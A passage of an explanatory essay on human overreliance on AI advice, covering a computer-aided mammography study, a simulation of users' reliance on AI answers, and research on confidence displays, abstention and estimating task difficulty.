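| Marked only other areas | 53% | 66% | −13 points |
| Marked nothing | 21% | 46% | −25 points |

The cancers that the computer left unmarked were hard for people too. Clinicians found fewer than half of them without its help, and only about a fifth with it. Six experienced clinicians later re-examined the cancers, and the researchers concluded that six of the 30 were probably invisible on a mammogram. When those six were excluded, clinicians found the cancer in 33 per cent of unmarked images with the computer's help and 54 per cent without it.

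The clinicians were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so those with the computer may simply have been less inclined to refer anyone. They referred fewer patients of every kind, including those whose cancer the computer had marked correctly and those who had no cancer. If we take the 9-point difference on correctly marked cancers as a measure of this tendency, about 16 points of the 25-point difference on unmarked images remain.

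The program marked so many harmless areas that the clinicians had good reason to find an unmarked image reassuring. In each set of 60 mammograms in the original trial, only one or two unmarked images showed cancer and between six and eleven did not. In the new set, 9 of the 27 unmarked images showed cancer, and nobody had told the clinicians that the program would do worse.

Many of them apparently didn't notice. Only ten returned a questionnaire afterwards, but four of these thought the computer had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five thought its marks had been more useful. Eight thought the new cases were as easy as the old ones or easier.

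Studies of newer systems also find that wrong suggestions mislead radiologists. According to Inside Precision Medicine, a later study in *Radiology* by Dratsch and colleagues found that AI suggestions could make clinicians at every level of experience read mammograms less accurately. The article doesn't indicate that the researchers varied the difficulty of the images, so we can't tell from it whether the harm is greatest on the hardest ones.

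### A simulation of many users

A computer model can be used to study combinations of task difficulty and AI quality that no experiment has tried, though it only shows what follows from its assumptions. Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulated 400 users who repeatedly chose whether to solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer or check it. The simulated users learned how good the AI was from the results.

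Biswas measures overreliance as how often users accept an unchecked answer, multiplied by how wrong that answer is. In the simulation, overreliance on a poor AI rose from about 0.02 on the easiest tasks to 0.38 on the hardest. With a good AI, it reached only 0.16 on the hardest.

Much of the rise follows from the way Biswas built the model. In it, harder tasks make the AI less accurate, make users worse at both solving tasks and spotting errors, and make checking take more effort. Measured overreliance also goes up when the AI errs more, even if users make the best possible choices. In one of Biswas's examples, a user who is right to accept every answer still has an overreliance of 0.15. Biswas presents the model as a theoretical tool, not a forecast.

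The simulation is more useful for suggesting what to test. In one version, users could see how many others had accepted answers without checking, which made them more likely to do the same. With hard tasks and a poor AI, they checked only 4 per cent of the time. Making checks much easier raised this to 12 per cent, but letting users see when others checked could raise it to nearly 100 per cent. Whether real people would respond like this is unknown.

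### Does showing the AI's confidence help?

The most obvious remedy is to show how confident the AI is in each answer. A useful display would lead people to accept fewer of the AI's wrong answers on hard items without rejecting many of its right ones.

A good display of the AI's confidence could turn the loss in the earlier example into a gain. Suppose that, on 100 hard items, the person would get 50 right and the AI 35. The AI has high confidence on 30 items and gets 21 of them right, and has low confidence on the other 70 and gets 14 right. A person who follows the AI only when its confidence is high, and is right half the time on the rest, will get 21 + 35 = 56 items right, compared with 50 when working alone and 35 when always following the AI.

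This person follows the AI's wrong answers on 9 items instead of 65, but also no longer follows 14 of its right answers. Some such loss is unavoidable unless the display separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, so a remedy can pass the test even if it reduces the use of correct advice. The benefit disappears if the AI is confident about everything, because the person then follows it on all 100 items and gets 35 right.

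*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.18 to 0.31 between how hard language models rated an item and how often they got it wrong. The models rated almost every item as easy, and one put all 250 items in the two easiest categories. Still, for six of the seven models, the error rate rose steadily with rated difficulty, so a display that compared items with one another might work better than one that showed the model's raw rating.

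In the map study, Ha and colleagues tested whether a confidence display changes how people use the AI's suggestions. Some participants saw the suggestions as plain dots. Others saw the AI's confidence in each suggestion as a percentage, the word that had most influenced it, or both. None of these displays significantly changed how often people used the suggestions or how many irrelevant ones they accepted, on either map.

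This is weak evidence against confidence displays, because each group had only about 38 people and there was little overreliance to reduce. People could also read the whole post in a second or two, which told them far more than a percentage did. The display would matter more on a task where checking the AI's answer takes longer.

Results from other tasks are mixed. Ha and colleagues cite a study of income prediction in which showing the AI's confidence helped people trust it when they should. But in the income experiment by Ma and colleagues, seeing the AI's confidence made people agree with it more, whether it was right or wrong. The people who sorted noisy photographs used the classifier's confidence well, and the feedback they got probably helped.

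Confidence displays may also help least when the model is very uncertain, which is when people need them most. Ha and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhao and colleagues (2023) on forecasting college admissions. When the model was fairly certain, a good display of its uncertainty helped people use its predictions appropriately. When the model was very uncertain, the display made no significant difference to their trust. None of these studies separately measured how often people accepted right and wrong answers on hard items, which one would need to know to tell whether their reliance was appropriate.

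Another option is for the AI to decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. In the example with 100 hard items, an AI that gave no answer on the 70 low-confidence ones would leave the person with the same 56 right answers, without having to interpret a percentage or resist a plausible mistake. Zhou and colleagues recommend this for medicine and other critical areas, either by training models to refuse or by adding a second AI to supervise the first. It works only if people don't take silence as an answer, as the clinicians who saw an unmarked mammogram seem to have done when they read it as a sign that the patient was healthy.

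Ha and colleagues suggest that software should detect how hard a task is and offer more help on harder tasks. That is good advice if the AI is still better than the person on the hard tasks, as it probably was on their map. If it isn't, the software would encourage people to use the AI on the tasks where they should rely on themselves.

Such software would also have to judge what people find hard, which language models do badly. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), even the most advanced models failed to rank exam questions by how hard they were for people, and they generally rated the questions as easier than they were. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites a similar result by Brant and colleagues, in which ten models underestimated the difficulty of questions in a Brazilian school test with 1,031 items. Software can avoid this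 problem by estimating difficulty from people's own answers, as Ma and colleagues did. It would still need the AI's record on the same kind of question before it could recommend relying on the person or the AI.
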